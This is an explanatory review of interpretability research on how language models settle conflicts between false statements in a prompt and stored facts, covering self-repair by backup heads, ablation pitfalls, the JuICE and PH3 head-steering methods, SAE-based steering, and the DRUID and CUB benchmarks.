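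Ahmad and colleagues argue that even the apparent backups are not switched on by damage. They asked four chat models whether short statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for over half of the verdict. They then shifted these neurons step by step towards their values on the opposite statement. A component that is switched on by damage should stay at its usual level until the shift reaches some threshold. Instead, 68 of the 81 downstream components tested responded roughly in proportion to the shift, and 52 of those 68 moved in the direction that offsets it.

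This fits the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which contributed 0.57 points before anyone removed the main heads. The evidence is too narrow to support one explanation for all self-repair, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and they studied only a one-word verdict.

Newer models also seem to contain more of the erasure that makes attribution misleading. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern, so studying GPT-2 would not reveal it.

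This kind of correction is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. The heads that Dotsinski and colleagues changed are in layers 27 to 31 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, so it is probably not the main reason why changing them had so little effect.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models on the name sentences. They removed enough of the top heads from each model to take away about 0.8 points of direct effect, because these heads contribute different amounts in different models.

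| Model | Direct effect removed | Fall in the gap | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means that removing the heads strengthened the model's preference for the right name. In the three smallest models, ablation would make heads that supply a good part of the answer look useless or even harmful.

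The difference arises partly because copy suppression is weaker in the larger models. It takes about 1.1 points off the gap in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so removing the copying heads relieves less suppression. The larger models still have backups. When Gupta and colleagues stopped selected heads in Pythia-12B from responding, the damage increased by 0.30 points. But the changes across all the remaining heads added up to little, perhaps because some of them worked against the answer.

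If knowledge conflicts follow the same pattern, ablation results from models of different sizes are hard to compare. Yu and colleagues looked for heads mainly in Pythia-1.4B, while Ortu and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 small and used Pythia-6.9B to check their findings. A head could appear more important in Pythia-6.9B than in Pythia-1.4B only because the larger model restores less of the head's effect after it is removed.

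### Which conflict results depend on which measure

The conflict studies have mostly used direct effects to find heads and total effects to test them.

| Study | How the heads were found | How the heads were tested |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, L15H7 | Logit attribution for a shortlist, then scaling | Scaling one head |
| Ortu and colleagues, L10H7 and L11H10 | Logit attribution | Removing both heads; boosting their attention |
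| Jin and colleagues, PH3 | Path patching | Removing many heads |
| Dotsinski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Logit attribution | Removing one head; boosting two others |

The evidence for L10H7 and L11H10 is fairly safe from self-repair. L11H10 is in the last attention layer of GPT-2 small, so only one MLP and the normalisation can respond to its removal. L10H7 is one layer earlier. Removing it alone would raise the false answer's score, and L11H10 would then probably suppress that answer more strongly. Ortu and colleagues avoided this problem by removing both heads together.

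The figures for the copying heads are less reliable measures of importance. L9H6 and L9H9 supply most of layer 9's contribution to the false answer's lead, but L10H7 then reduces that lead. Removing the two heads would leave L10H7 with less to suppress, and other copying heads might replace them. The two heads' share measures what they write, so removing them might change the answer much less than that share suggests.

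Yu and colleagues face the opposite risk, because they made their final choice by changing heads in a running model. They could have missed a head that normally supplies the stored capital if other components compensated for the change. Their best setting also reversed the output of L15H7, which is a stronger change than removing it. The resulting jump in false capitals shows what the head can do at an extreme setting, but is weaker evidence of its ordinary importance.

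Jin and colleagues ranked heads by direct effect, but they measured success rates by running the model without the selected heads. Those rates therefore already include any self-repair and are not inflated by it. Self-repair could still make a correct ranking look poor. For example, PH3's modest effect on capitals in Phi-2 might mean that other heads compensated for the ones it removed.

Self-repair also makes it harder to tell whether a circuit carries over from one kind of prompt to another. Suppose a head has the same direct effect on a repeated sentence and on a question, but backup heads compensate for its removal only on the question. Ablation would then make the head look important only for the repeated sentence.

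Backup heads can also act without any ablation. Rushing and Nanda point out that those in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names in ordinary text. A circuit found on intact runs of one template would leave such heads out, though they might matter most on another kind of prompt. If so, the model would behave the same way on both kinds of prompt, but the known circuit would explain its behaviour only on the first.

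### Finding a fact and changing it

It is tempting to settle disagreements between measures by intervening: if changing a component changes the answer, the component must be the right one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested a version of this reasoning on MLP layers. Meng and colleagues had used their scramble-and-restore experiment to choose which layer's weights to edit. Hase and colleagues checked whether this tracing predicts the best layer for each individual fact:

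1. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly.
2. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability each layer restored.
3. They used Meng and colleagues' editing method to replace the fact at each of several layers, and recorded how well each edit worked.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to replace (a correlation of −0.13).

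Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. Over 96% of edits succeeded at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others have stored.

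A successful intervention on a conflict head does not confirm that the model normally settles the conflict there, but location can still matter. In GPT-2 small, boosting L10H7 and L11H10 brought out the stored answer while boosting random heads did not, so attribution did identify useful heads in that case. Also, the facts that Hase and colleagues edited were stored in MLP weights, which may be easier to override from elsewhere than a head that moves a particular word.

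### Partial remedies

Path patching freezes backup heads so that they can't compensate for the patched head. In Wang and colleagues' version, the MLPs can still respond, so the result includes any erasure by MLPs. It therefore estimates what a head passes on to the output better than logit attribution does. However, it can't show whether the model could do without the head, and it misses heads that work through other heads unless researchers patch those paths too.

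A more careful choice of replacement value also helps. Setting a component to zero looks neutral, but zero may be far from any value the component normally takes. Ahmad and colleagues place every replacement on a scale where 1 is the component's value on the original prompt, −1 is its value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. A replacement value $v$ falls at

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

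where $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the opposite prompt's value minus the original one. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on a false one. Setting it to zero gives 2 × (3 − 0) / (−2) = −3. Instead of removing the signal that the statement is true, the ablation creates a signal for "false" three times as strong as normal. PH3 sets heads to zero, so part of its effect could come from overshooting in this way.

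Resampling replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, which keeps the value within its normal range. The result depends on which prompt is used, so averaging out the noise takes many replacements. Resampling also doesn't stop later components from responding to the change.

Removing sets of heads can expose backups that removing any single head would not. Gong and colleagues remove the known heads, then remove each remaining head in turn, looking for heads whose removal now does more damage than it did in the intact model. On the name sentences, this method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone.

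The method depends on starting with the right set of heads. When Gong and colleagues started with other groups of three heads that did similar damage, it identified the backup heads no better than chance. Its scores also correlated only weakly with measured repair on a wider range of tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. Checking every combination of heads is impractical, since even Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets. In a partial search, Wang and colleagues found sets whose removal had effects on the circuit and the full model that differed by up to 87% of the original gap between the names.

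*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* reports that the same head may support both the stored answer and the prompt's answer. Removing such a head can weaken both, which also makes large removals hard to interpret in knowledge conflicts. A more selective test would remove the copying heads L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 on the Redefine prompts, once with the rest of the model free to change in response and once with the later heads held at their original outputs. The difference between the two results would measure how much the later heads compensate. Repeating the test on questions would show whether the same heads compensate when the wording changes.

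## Coherent paragraphs that reverse the role of some heads

In most of the tests so far, the false statement was a single sentence. Li, Chen and Tong, in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, expanded it into a paragraph and found that some heads then pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Their method, JuICE, works around this by using only heads that help with both kinds of conflict.

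### One fact in three prompts

Li, Chen and Tong's dataset, ParaConflict, has 2,146 facts of the six kinds on which they tested PH3, including world capitals and athletes' sports. They took the facts from Wikidata, checked them with GPT-4 and by hand, and wrote three prompts for each.

| Condition | Prompt |
|---|---|
| No conflict | "Lebron James plays the sport of" |
| Substitution conflict | "Lebron James plays the sport of tennis. Lebron James plays the sport of" |
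| Coherent conflict | The false sentence, three sentences praising his career in tennis, a question about his sport, and the start of the answer |

They tested six base models, which have had no training to follow instructions: Gemma-2b, LLaMA2-7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 7B, Phi-2 and StableLM 2 1.6B. When there was no conflict, the models answered 60–83% of the questions correctly, averaged over the six kinds of fact. One false sentence reduced this to 11–32%, and a false paragraph to less than 2% in every model.

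Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on the same passages. The passages increased the share of answers taken from the prompt in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points over the single sentence.

Coherence may not be the only cause, because the paragraph is also longer and repeats the false answer. The LeBron James passage contains "tennis" four times. Fouilhé and colleagues found that stating the false sentence twice was enough to make every Pythia model prefer the prompt's answer on 85–97% of questions about capitals. Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's preference for the false capital from 29% to 93%. But the same text lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in one Ministral model, so length alone can't explain why the coherent passages worked in every model.

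### Removing layers from Gemma-2b

To see how the kind of conflict affects the model's components, Li, Chen and Tong zeroed the output of the attention module (all the heads in a layer), the MLP, or both, one layer at a time across Gemma-2b's 26 layers. They used capitals that the model named correctly when the prompt contained no false statement, and measured the probability of the first token of the stored answer.

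With no conflict, removing almost any component made the stored answer less likely. With a substitution conflict, some removals made it more likely and others made it less likely. With a coherent conflict, almost every removal made it more likely. Removing a single component made the stored answer more likely in all three conditions for only six attention modules and one MLP. Removing a layer's attention module and MLP together did not do so in all three conditions for any layer.

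The experiment shows that a component's measured effect depends heavily on the prompt, which is a problem for any method that finds heads on one kind of prompt and removes them on another. This doesn't mean that most components change their function. Without a conflict, the model already answers correctly, so general damage will usually make the right answer less likely. After a false paragraph, the stored answer's probability starts close to zero and can hardly fall, and anything that disrupts copying may raise it.

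### Four heads, two of which reverse

Li, Chen and Tong then removed heads one at a time. They chose the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in substitution conflicts, and removed each of the same four in coherent conflicts. The table shows how each removal changed the probabilities of the two answers.

| Head removed | Substitution: prompt's answer | Substitution: stored answer | Coherent: prompt's answer | Coherent: stored answer |
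|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

The paper calls these four heads "context heads", which is confusing because removing them helped the prompt's answer in the substitution conflicts. In the usual terminology, they acted as memory heads there. In the coherent conflicts, L9H3 and L13H5 acted as context heads instead, and removing them hurt the prompt's answer and helped the stored one.

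Removing L13H5 to make Gemma-2b follow its prompt would therefore work after a single sentence but have the opposite effect after a paragraph. It is less clear what we can conclude from the reversal about the heads themselves. In coherent conflicts, removing almost any attention module helped the stored answer, so removing a head with no special role might help it too, and the table has no such heads for comparison. The measurements also include the responses of later components, so L9H3 might write much the same thing in both cases while the layers after it respond differently. Logit attribution on both kinds of prompt would help separate these possibilities.

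The evidence also comes from four heads in one model, on one kind of fact. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) ranked the heads of three newer model families on both kinds of ParaConflict prompt, but it compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version and did not compare the two kinds of conflict. Its results therefore don't show how common reversals are.

### Why helpful changes can cancel out

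Removing more heads at once can also help the stored answer less. Li, Chen and Tong used a small part of the capitals data to find heads whose individual removal helped the stored answer in coherent conflicts. They then removed the heads with the largest effects together on the remaining questions. The stored answer's probability rose from 0.03 with no heads removed to 0.12 without the top head and 0.24 without the top three, but was only 0.14 without the top ten.

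They explain the drop with the two-layer transformer that they also used to derive the frequency effect. It has one head per layer:

1. The first head marks each word with the word that came before it.
2. The second head uses these marks to find the word it should copy from the prompt. It also attends to the subject and can recall the stored fact.
3. If someone removes the first head, the second can no longer find the word to copy, so it mainly recalls the fact.
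4. If someone removes both heads, nothing is left to recall the fact.

When copying is stronger than recall, removing either head alone reduces support for the prompt's answer, so each looks like a context head. But once the first head is gone, the second becomes useful for memory, so removing both is a mistake. An invented example shows what the second head might add to each answer's score.

| Change | Prompt's answer | Stored answer |
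|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | +1 |
| Remove the first head | 0 | +3 |
| Remove both heads | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the first head and subtract the second head's original output | −4 | +2 |

The last row shows the idea behind JuICE. The second head's original output mostly supported copying, so subtracting it reduces support for the prompt's answer. The head's new output, which supports the stored fact, remains.

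This model shows that such cancellation is possible, but not that it caused the drop in Gemma-2b. Removing ten heads may have done more general damage than removing three, or other components may have compensated for the removed heads.

### How JuICE works

JuICE first chooses its heads and then changes their outputs:

1. Take four example facts and write each one as a prompt with no conflict, a substitution conflict and a coherent conflict.
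2. Turn each head up and down by several factors, one head at a time, and record how the probability of the desired answer changes.
3. Make one list of heads that help when turned up and another of heads that help when turned down. Drop any head that hurts the desired answer in any of the three conditions.
4. Add up each remaining head's scores across the conditions. Keep the top five in each list for the smaller models and the top ten for the larger ones.
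5. Run the model on a new prompt and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
6. Run the same prompt again, adding a multiple of each saved output to what the head now produces. The multiple is positive for heads in the first list and negative for those in the second.

Li, Chen and Tong tuned the multiples on validation data, between 0 and 5 for the first list and between 0 and −3 for the second. The method needs no training, but each prediction takes two runs and some memory for the saved outputs.

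When the aim was to restore the stored answer, all the heads were chosen using questions about capitals. The next table shows accuracy on coherent conflicts, averaged over the six kinds of fact. "One run" is a version that scales JuICE's heads directly in a single run.

| Model | No conflict, unchanged (%) | Coherent, unchanged (%) | PH3 (%) | One run (%) | JuICE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 78.1 | 0.2 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
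| LLaMA2-7B | 82.5 | 0.2 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.7 | 0.4 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 84.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 77.0 | 1.8 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 66.5 |
| Phi-2 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 50.2 |
| StableLM 2 | 59.8 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 63.5 |

The second run added between 3 and 21 points. In Llama 3 8B, though, JuICE had most of its advantage over PH3 with just one run. The choice of heads probably contributed, but so could the method of changing them, since PH3 sets heads to zero while JuICE turns some up and others down by tuned amounts.

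Telling Llama 3 8B to ignore the false text and rely on its memory raised its accuracy in substitution conflicts from 11.0% to 70.1%. With the same instruction, its accuracy in coherent conflicts was only 3.7%.

### Changing the topic and the kind of conflict together

In LLaMA2-7B, the heads PH3 found on single sentences about capitals also transferred to other subjects and to documents about capitals. The results below are from tests on the same model in which both the subject and the kind of conflict changed.

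| Facts | PH3, substitution (%) | PH3, coherent (%) | JuICE, substitution (%) | JuICE, coherent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 95.7 | 90.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Official languages | 90.7 | 84.0 | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| Book authors | 92.0 | 70.9 | 91.1 | 88.5 |
| Athletes' sports | 87.4 | 37.5 | 88.6 | 91.0 |
| Company founders | 52.2 | 32.6 | 51.9 | 54.1 |
| Company headquarters | 74.0 | 12.1 | 74.3 | 73.6 |

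PH3 matched JuICE in substitution conflicts, but in coherent conflicts it fell far behind on sports and headquarters. Testing one change at a time would have made PH3's heads look more general than they are. The low scores for founders are less of a problem, because LLaMA2-7B named only 57.5% of the founders even without a false statement.

JuICE also failed in some cases. In Phi-2, it reached only 2.1% on headquarters in coherent conflicts, although the model had learned 36.2% of these facts. In OLMo 7B, it reached 48.3% on sports, compared with 84.8% when there was no conflict.

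The heads seem fairly robust to small changes in the examples and wording. In Gemma-2b, a single example fact was enough to find good heads. Li, Chen and Tong also reworded the prompts for three models, using five templates for each kind of conflict. JuICE's average accuracy fell by 3 to 14 points with the new wording but stayed at or above 64%, while the same models without JuICE scored below 4%.

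The rewordings were mild, however. In the substitution conflicts, a phrase such as "As we all know" was added before both sentences, so the model could still copy the answer by repeating the false sentence. The coherent passages still ended with a question and the beginning of its answer. Both changes were smaller than replacing the repeated sentence with a question, which had greatly changed GPT-2's answers to the "Redefine" prompts.

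### Making a model follow a passage

JuICE can also strengthen the prompt's influence. Li, Chen and Tong tested this on NQ-Swap, which takes questions and passages from Natural Questions and replaces the right answer in the passage with another name. They chose the heads using a different task, in which the model had to end a proverb with an unusual word, such as "early" after "Better late than".

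They also compared JuICE with context-aware decoding, which runs the model with and without the passage and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. Context-aware decoding doesn't select or change any heads. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer.

| Model | Unchanged (%) | PH3 (%) | Context-aware decoding (%) | JuICE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 38.7 | 51.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
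| LLaMA2-7B | 24.5 | 48.2 | 29.8 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.5 | 25.3 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 17.1 | 29.4 | 41.0 | 27.4 |
| Phi-2 | 24.8 | 24.6 | 41.1 | 30.1 |
| StableLM 2 | 10.4 | 11.5 | 37.0 | 13.0 |

JuICE improved every model, so heads chosen on proverbs helped somewhat with passages. But it clearly beat context-aware decoding only in LLaMA2-7B, and it scored 11 to 24 points lower than that method in OLMo 7B, Phi-2 and StableLM 2. The paper's claim that JuICE is the best method overall rests on an average that also includes four other tasks, one of which is the proverb task used to choose the heads.

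### Steering without localisation

JuICE renews support for steering with a small set of heads, but it is much weaker evidence that the model normally resolves conflicts in these heads. JuICE selects heads by testing whether scaling them changes the answer, so the heads it selects are by definition useful for steering. It also discards heads whose effects change sign. L9H3 and L13H5 may be important to the model's ordinary behaviour in both kinds of conflict, but JuICE would leave them out because adjusting them has unreliable effects.

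Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful edit can mislead researchers about which attention heads matter, as it can with the MLP layers that Hase and colleagues studied. They started from an earlier method for making a 7-billion-parameter chat model more truthful. The method finds the 16 of the model's 1,024 heads whose activity best distinguishes true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to their outputs. Editing 16 random heads instead worked much less well, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

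Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing a random set now often worked as well as editing the chosen one, and both worked about as well as an edit spread over all the heads. Five of 24 randomly drawn single heads also worked about as well. The original comparison had favoured the chosen heads because it used the same activity to select the heads and to calculate the edit.

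The result does not transfer directly to JuICE, which only rescales what a head already produces and so has far less freedom than a trained edit. Random heads can also have little effect in knowledge conflicts. Pandere and colleagues replaced the outputs of five selected context heads with their averages, which reduced how often three base models followed a one-sentence false statement by 31 to 83 percentage points. Doing the same to random sets of five heads from the same layers changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. This is good evidence that the selected heads affect the answer on those prompts. But Wang and Veitch show why a comparison with random heads can't establish that no other heads would work as well. Li, Chen and Tong do not include random heads among JuICE's baselines.

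### Later ways of choosing components

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, applied JuICE to conflicts inside a model's memory. They trained four models on contradictory biographies of invented people, such as two that named different universities for the same person. For each answer, they found the 30 heads that contributed most to it, then amplified the heads that supported the answer they wanted. This switched the model to that answer in 84–99% of cases.

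They then dropped the heads that contributed strongly to both answers. Success rose to 97% or more, even though only 7 to 14 heads remained on average. On contradictory statements about real subjects, the same filter raised success in three models and left it unchanged in the fourth, and final rates were 56–87%. This supports the idea that heads contributing to both answers are poor targets for controlling which answer the model gives, but the prompts in the experiment contained no false statements.

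Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the cases. Intervening on these shared heads changed only 3–29% of the answers about real subjects. They take this as a sign that the model has no universal conflict circuit and that separate circuits recall the competing facts, though a more careful search might find shared parts.

Other methods don't select heads. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) built a single vector from 27 kinds of fact by comparing a model's internal state on relevant and irrelevant false contexts. Subtracting three times this vector could make the models copy from the context. Restoring recall took thirty times the vector, worked only at the position of the false answer, and made the text less fluent. The contexts were short sentences, so although the vector covers many subjects, it is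 little evidence of what would happen with coherent paragraphs.

Work from September 2026 tries to choose components more precisely by dividing the residual stream into features. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's internal vector as a combination of a few active features out of many. Here there were about 131,000 features per layer. Each feature has a direction $d_i$, and steering adds a multiple of it to the residual stream:

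$$h' = h + \alpha d_i.$$

Earlier methods steer dozens of features per layer, chosen because their activity correlates with following the passage. When Zhang and colleagues tested such features one at a time in Gemma-2-9B, a few worked better alone than the whole set did together. They concluded that many of the others add noise, and developed the following procedure:

1. In each of a range of layers, take the ten features that correlate best with following the passage.
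2. Turn up each feature alone on ten examples, and record which five features rise most in that layer and in each later one.
3. Draw an arrow from the first feature to each one it raised, and rank the features by the number of arrows they receive.
4. Test the top features individually on 200 examples. The layer of the most effective one is the key layer.
5. Steer the top features in the key layer and the layers before it, 8 to 15 in total.

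They tested the method on cases where the model had not given the passage's answer. On NQ-Swap, it changed 51–79% of the answers to the passage's answer, compared with 49–70% for the best earlier feature method. On a second dataset, Macnoise, it changed 59–76%, compared with 43–56%. The reported average improvement of 18% is relative and amounts to about 10 percentage points. More than half of the total gain comes from Gemma-2-9B on Macnoise, where the earlier method used poorly chosen layers.

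Zhang and colleagues also tested their features on another type of conflict, though their method doesn't look for features that work across types. They kept the features and strengths from the two datasets, which swap one answer in an existing passage, and applied them to FaithEval, whose passages are written entirely around a false answer. Accuracy rose from about 50% to about 60% in all three models. The earlier method's settings reduced it to between 11% and 22% in the two Llama models. So a small set of features can transfer from swapped answers to fuller passages without new tuning, though the gain is much smaller than on the original datasets.

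The features still do not identify a single place where the model resolves the conflict. Zhang and colleagues note that the model may have backup circuits that their method misses. They also found that Gemma's best feature, from layer 28, worked about as well when they added its direction at earlier layers, so the direction matters more than the exact layer.

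## Retrieved passages and real-world evidence

FaithEval's passages are fuller than a one-line template, but each still supports a single false answer. Text from a search engine can be long, hedged or only loosely related to the question, and it may state the answer once, far from the question, or not at all. PH3 makes several models follow false sentences from CounterFact almost every time, but it has hardly any effect when the passages come from Natural Questions. This result covers only the models' answers, so it doesn't show that the heads have stopped working. Few experiments have examined the heads on retrieved text.

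### What a search engine returns

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a dataset called DRUID from 1,329 claims that fact-checking websites had assessed. It pairs them with 5,490 pieces of evidence. One piece for each claim is the summary from the fact-checking article. The researchers collected the rest automatically:

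1. They searched for the claim on Google and Bing and took the top 20 results from each.
2. They split the pages into chunks of up to 200 words and dropped sentences that nearly repeated the claim.
3. They scored the chunks with a ranking model and chose up to four pages per claim.
4. They joined the best chunks from each page into one piece of evidence of at most 300 words.

People then judged whether each piece was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim. Half of the evidence (2,730 pieces) was relevant but insufficient to settle the claim. Of the rest, 1,760 pieces refuted the claim, 909 supported it and 91 were irrelevant.

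The table compares DRUID with two synthetic datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA. The CounterFact evidence comes from the "Redefine" prompts, recast as claims to verify. ConflictQA pairs answers that Llama 2 7B generated from memory with paragraphs that support or contradict them, some from Wikipedia and some from a language model.

| Property of the evidence | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
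| Average length in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Repeats the claim word for word | 50% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Average share of the claim's names that reappear | 75% | 69% | 56% |
| Contains hedging words | 0.06% | 15% | 37% |
| Refers to an outside source | 0% | 27% | 41% |

DRUID's repetition rate is low partly because the researchers removed near-copies of the claim. The contrast still matters for the heads that copy "Google" in the iPhone prompt, because they rely on an earlier occurrence of the same phrase. The answer in DRUID is also a verdict of True, False or None, and the evidence seldom contains those words, so a head that copies a name from the passage can't supply the answer directly.

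Clear conflicts with memory were less common in DRUID than in CounterFact. Evidence supporting a claim contradicted Llama 3.1 8B's own verdict 58% of the time in DRUID, compared with 97% in CounterFact. Hagström and colleagues call such conflicts rare in retrieved data. That is too strong for evidence that takes a side, but supporting evidence makes up only 17% of DRUID, so these conflicts account for about a tenth of the dataset.

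Retrieved passages also contradict one another. For 451 of the 1,329 claims, DRUID contains both supporting and refuting evidence. If a system retrieved both, the prompt would contain no single answer for a context head to promote. *Task Matters* (2025) tested a similar case by giving models one passage that agreed with their stored answer and one that contradicted it. When the task called for information from the passages, the models showed no strong preference for more plausible passages. When it called for their own knowledge, they relied on that knowledge more if the contradicting passage was implausible.

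### How much the evidence moves a model

Hagström and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B to judge each claim with and without the evidence. If an answer has probability $p$ without the evidence and $q$ with it, its rescaled change is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q-p}{1-p} & \text{if } q \ge p, \\[2ex] \dfrac{q-p}{p} & \text{if } q < p. \end{cases}$$

A rise thus counts as a share of the largest possible rise, and a fall as a share of the largest possible fall. The measure of context use, called ACU, is the average over the three answers:

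$$\text{ACU} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(D_{\text{True}}\Delta_{\text{True}} + D_{\text{False}}\Delta_{\text{False}} + D_{\text{None}}\Delta_{\text{None}}\right).$$

$D$ is 1 for the answer the evidence calls for and −1 for the other two. A negative score means the evidence moved the model the wrong way.

In one example, the false claim "Yahoo! Screen is owned by Sony" is also given as the evidence. Llama's probability for True rose from 0.25 to 0.84, while False fell from 0.65 to 0.05 and None from 0.10 to 0.09. The formula's three terms are about 0.79, 0.92 and 0.10, which give a score of 0.60. The paper reports 1.77, which is close to the sum of the terms, so its published scores seem to range from −3 to 3 rather than from −1 to 1.

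| Dataset | Llama, three examples in prompt | Llama, no examples | Pythia, three examples in prompt | Pythia, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.74 | 0.57 | −0.05 | 0.32 |
| ConflictQA | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| DRUID | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The paper concludes that synthetic datasets inflate estimates of context use. These averages only partly support this, because Llama's score on DRUID was its highest across the datasets when the prompt included examples and its lowest when it didn't. The researchers had also used DRUID to tune the prompts with examples, which may have raised the DRUID score.

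The conclusion fits supporting evidence better. On both synthetic datasets, supporting evidence moved the models much more than refuting evidence, which often moved them the wrong way. On DRUID, supporting evidence had less effect, and evidence rarely moved the models the wrong way. Hagström and colleagues suggest that CounterFact's odd sentences confuse the models. The form of the task could also contribute. In CounterFact, the supporting sentence is identical to the claim, so a model only has to detect a match, while the refuting sentence differs from it by one word.

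No single property of the evidence predicted its effect well. Llama followed long refuting passages less, and references to outside sources made little difference. Both models were more likely to follow refuting evidence from fact-checking sites, perhaps because it addresses the claim directly and assertively. These are correlations, so they don't show which property would change a model's answer if the others stayed the same.

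The only experiment on heads in this study used CounterFact. Removing heads from Pythia had much the same effects on the original sentences and on the same facts rewritten as claims to verify, which is modest evidence that the heads' influence carries over to a new task format. The researchers did not remove heads on DRUID, so their warning that earlier findings about components may not generalise is reasonable but untested there. Vague evidence could influence a model less even if every head processed it as before.

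### PH3 on three datasets

*CUB* applies a head-based method, PH3, to retrieved text. It tests seven techniques on 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1. Two are versions of PH3, one that strengthens the influence of the prompt and one that strengthens the influence of memory. The other five are fine-tuning, better prompts, two methods that adjust the final prediction by comparing it with the one made without the passage, and a "multi-agent" procedure in which the model checks whether the passage is relevant and then reviews its own answer.

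Each technique is tested on three types of context. A gold context supports the right answer, a conflicting one supports a different answer, and an irrelevant one doesn't help with the question. For gold and conflicting contexts, the score is the percentage of answers that match the context. For irrelevant ones, it is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the same answer as it did without any context. The contexts average 46 characters in CounterFact, 700 in DRUID and 1,810 in Natural Questions.

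*CUB* includes PH3 results for six models. The table shows their scores on conflicting contexts before and after PH3 removes attention heads to strengthen the prompt's influence.

| Model | CounterFact | Natural Questions | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4 → 99.4 | 37.6 → 36.4 | 7.3 → 11.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 56.5 → 89.7 | 43.9 → 46.3 | 9.4 → 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.1 → 99.0 | 41.1 → 40.9 | 11.6 → 40.4 |
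| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 31.7 → 42.5 | 62.8 → 59.9 | 70.3 → 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 → 96.3 | 65.6 → 63.6 | 23.6 → 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 25.9 → 84.0 | 65.0 → 64.4 | 57.1 → 54.7 |

On average, the score rose by 35 points on CounterFact and 8 on DRUID, and fell by 1 on Natural Questions. Along with the gains on CounterFact, removing the heads reduced how often Qwen2.5 7B kept its original answer when given an irrelevant sentence, from 79.0% to 16.7%. The version of PH3 that strengthens memory hardly changed the models' average score on irrelevant Natural Questions passages.

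No technique did well on every type of context. On Natural Questions and DRUID, the gains on one type roughly cancelled the losses on another. The multi-agent procedure was often the best at ignoring irrelevant text. It raised the 7B chat model's score on such text in Natural Questions from 31.0% to 73.3%, but lowered the model's score on gold passages from 76.2% to 66.1%.

### Why the CounterFact scores look so good

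*CUB* attributes part of the CounterFact gains to a weak default prompt. For Natural Questions and DRUID, the default prompt included instructions and worked examples. For CounterFact, it was just the false statement and the sentence to complete, with a short instruction added for the Qwen chat models. Better prompts alone raised the score on conflicting sentences from 56.5% to 99.6% in Pythia and from 2.6% to 100% in GPT-4.1 mini. They also beat PH3 in four of the six models, so PH3 may have been correcting a problem that a better prompt would have solved. *CUB* does not combine PH3 with the better prompts, so its results don't show whether removing heads would still help.

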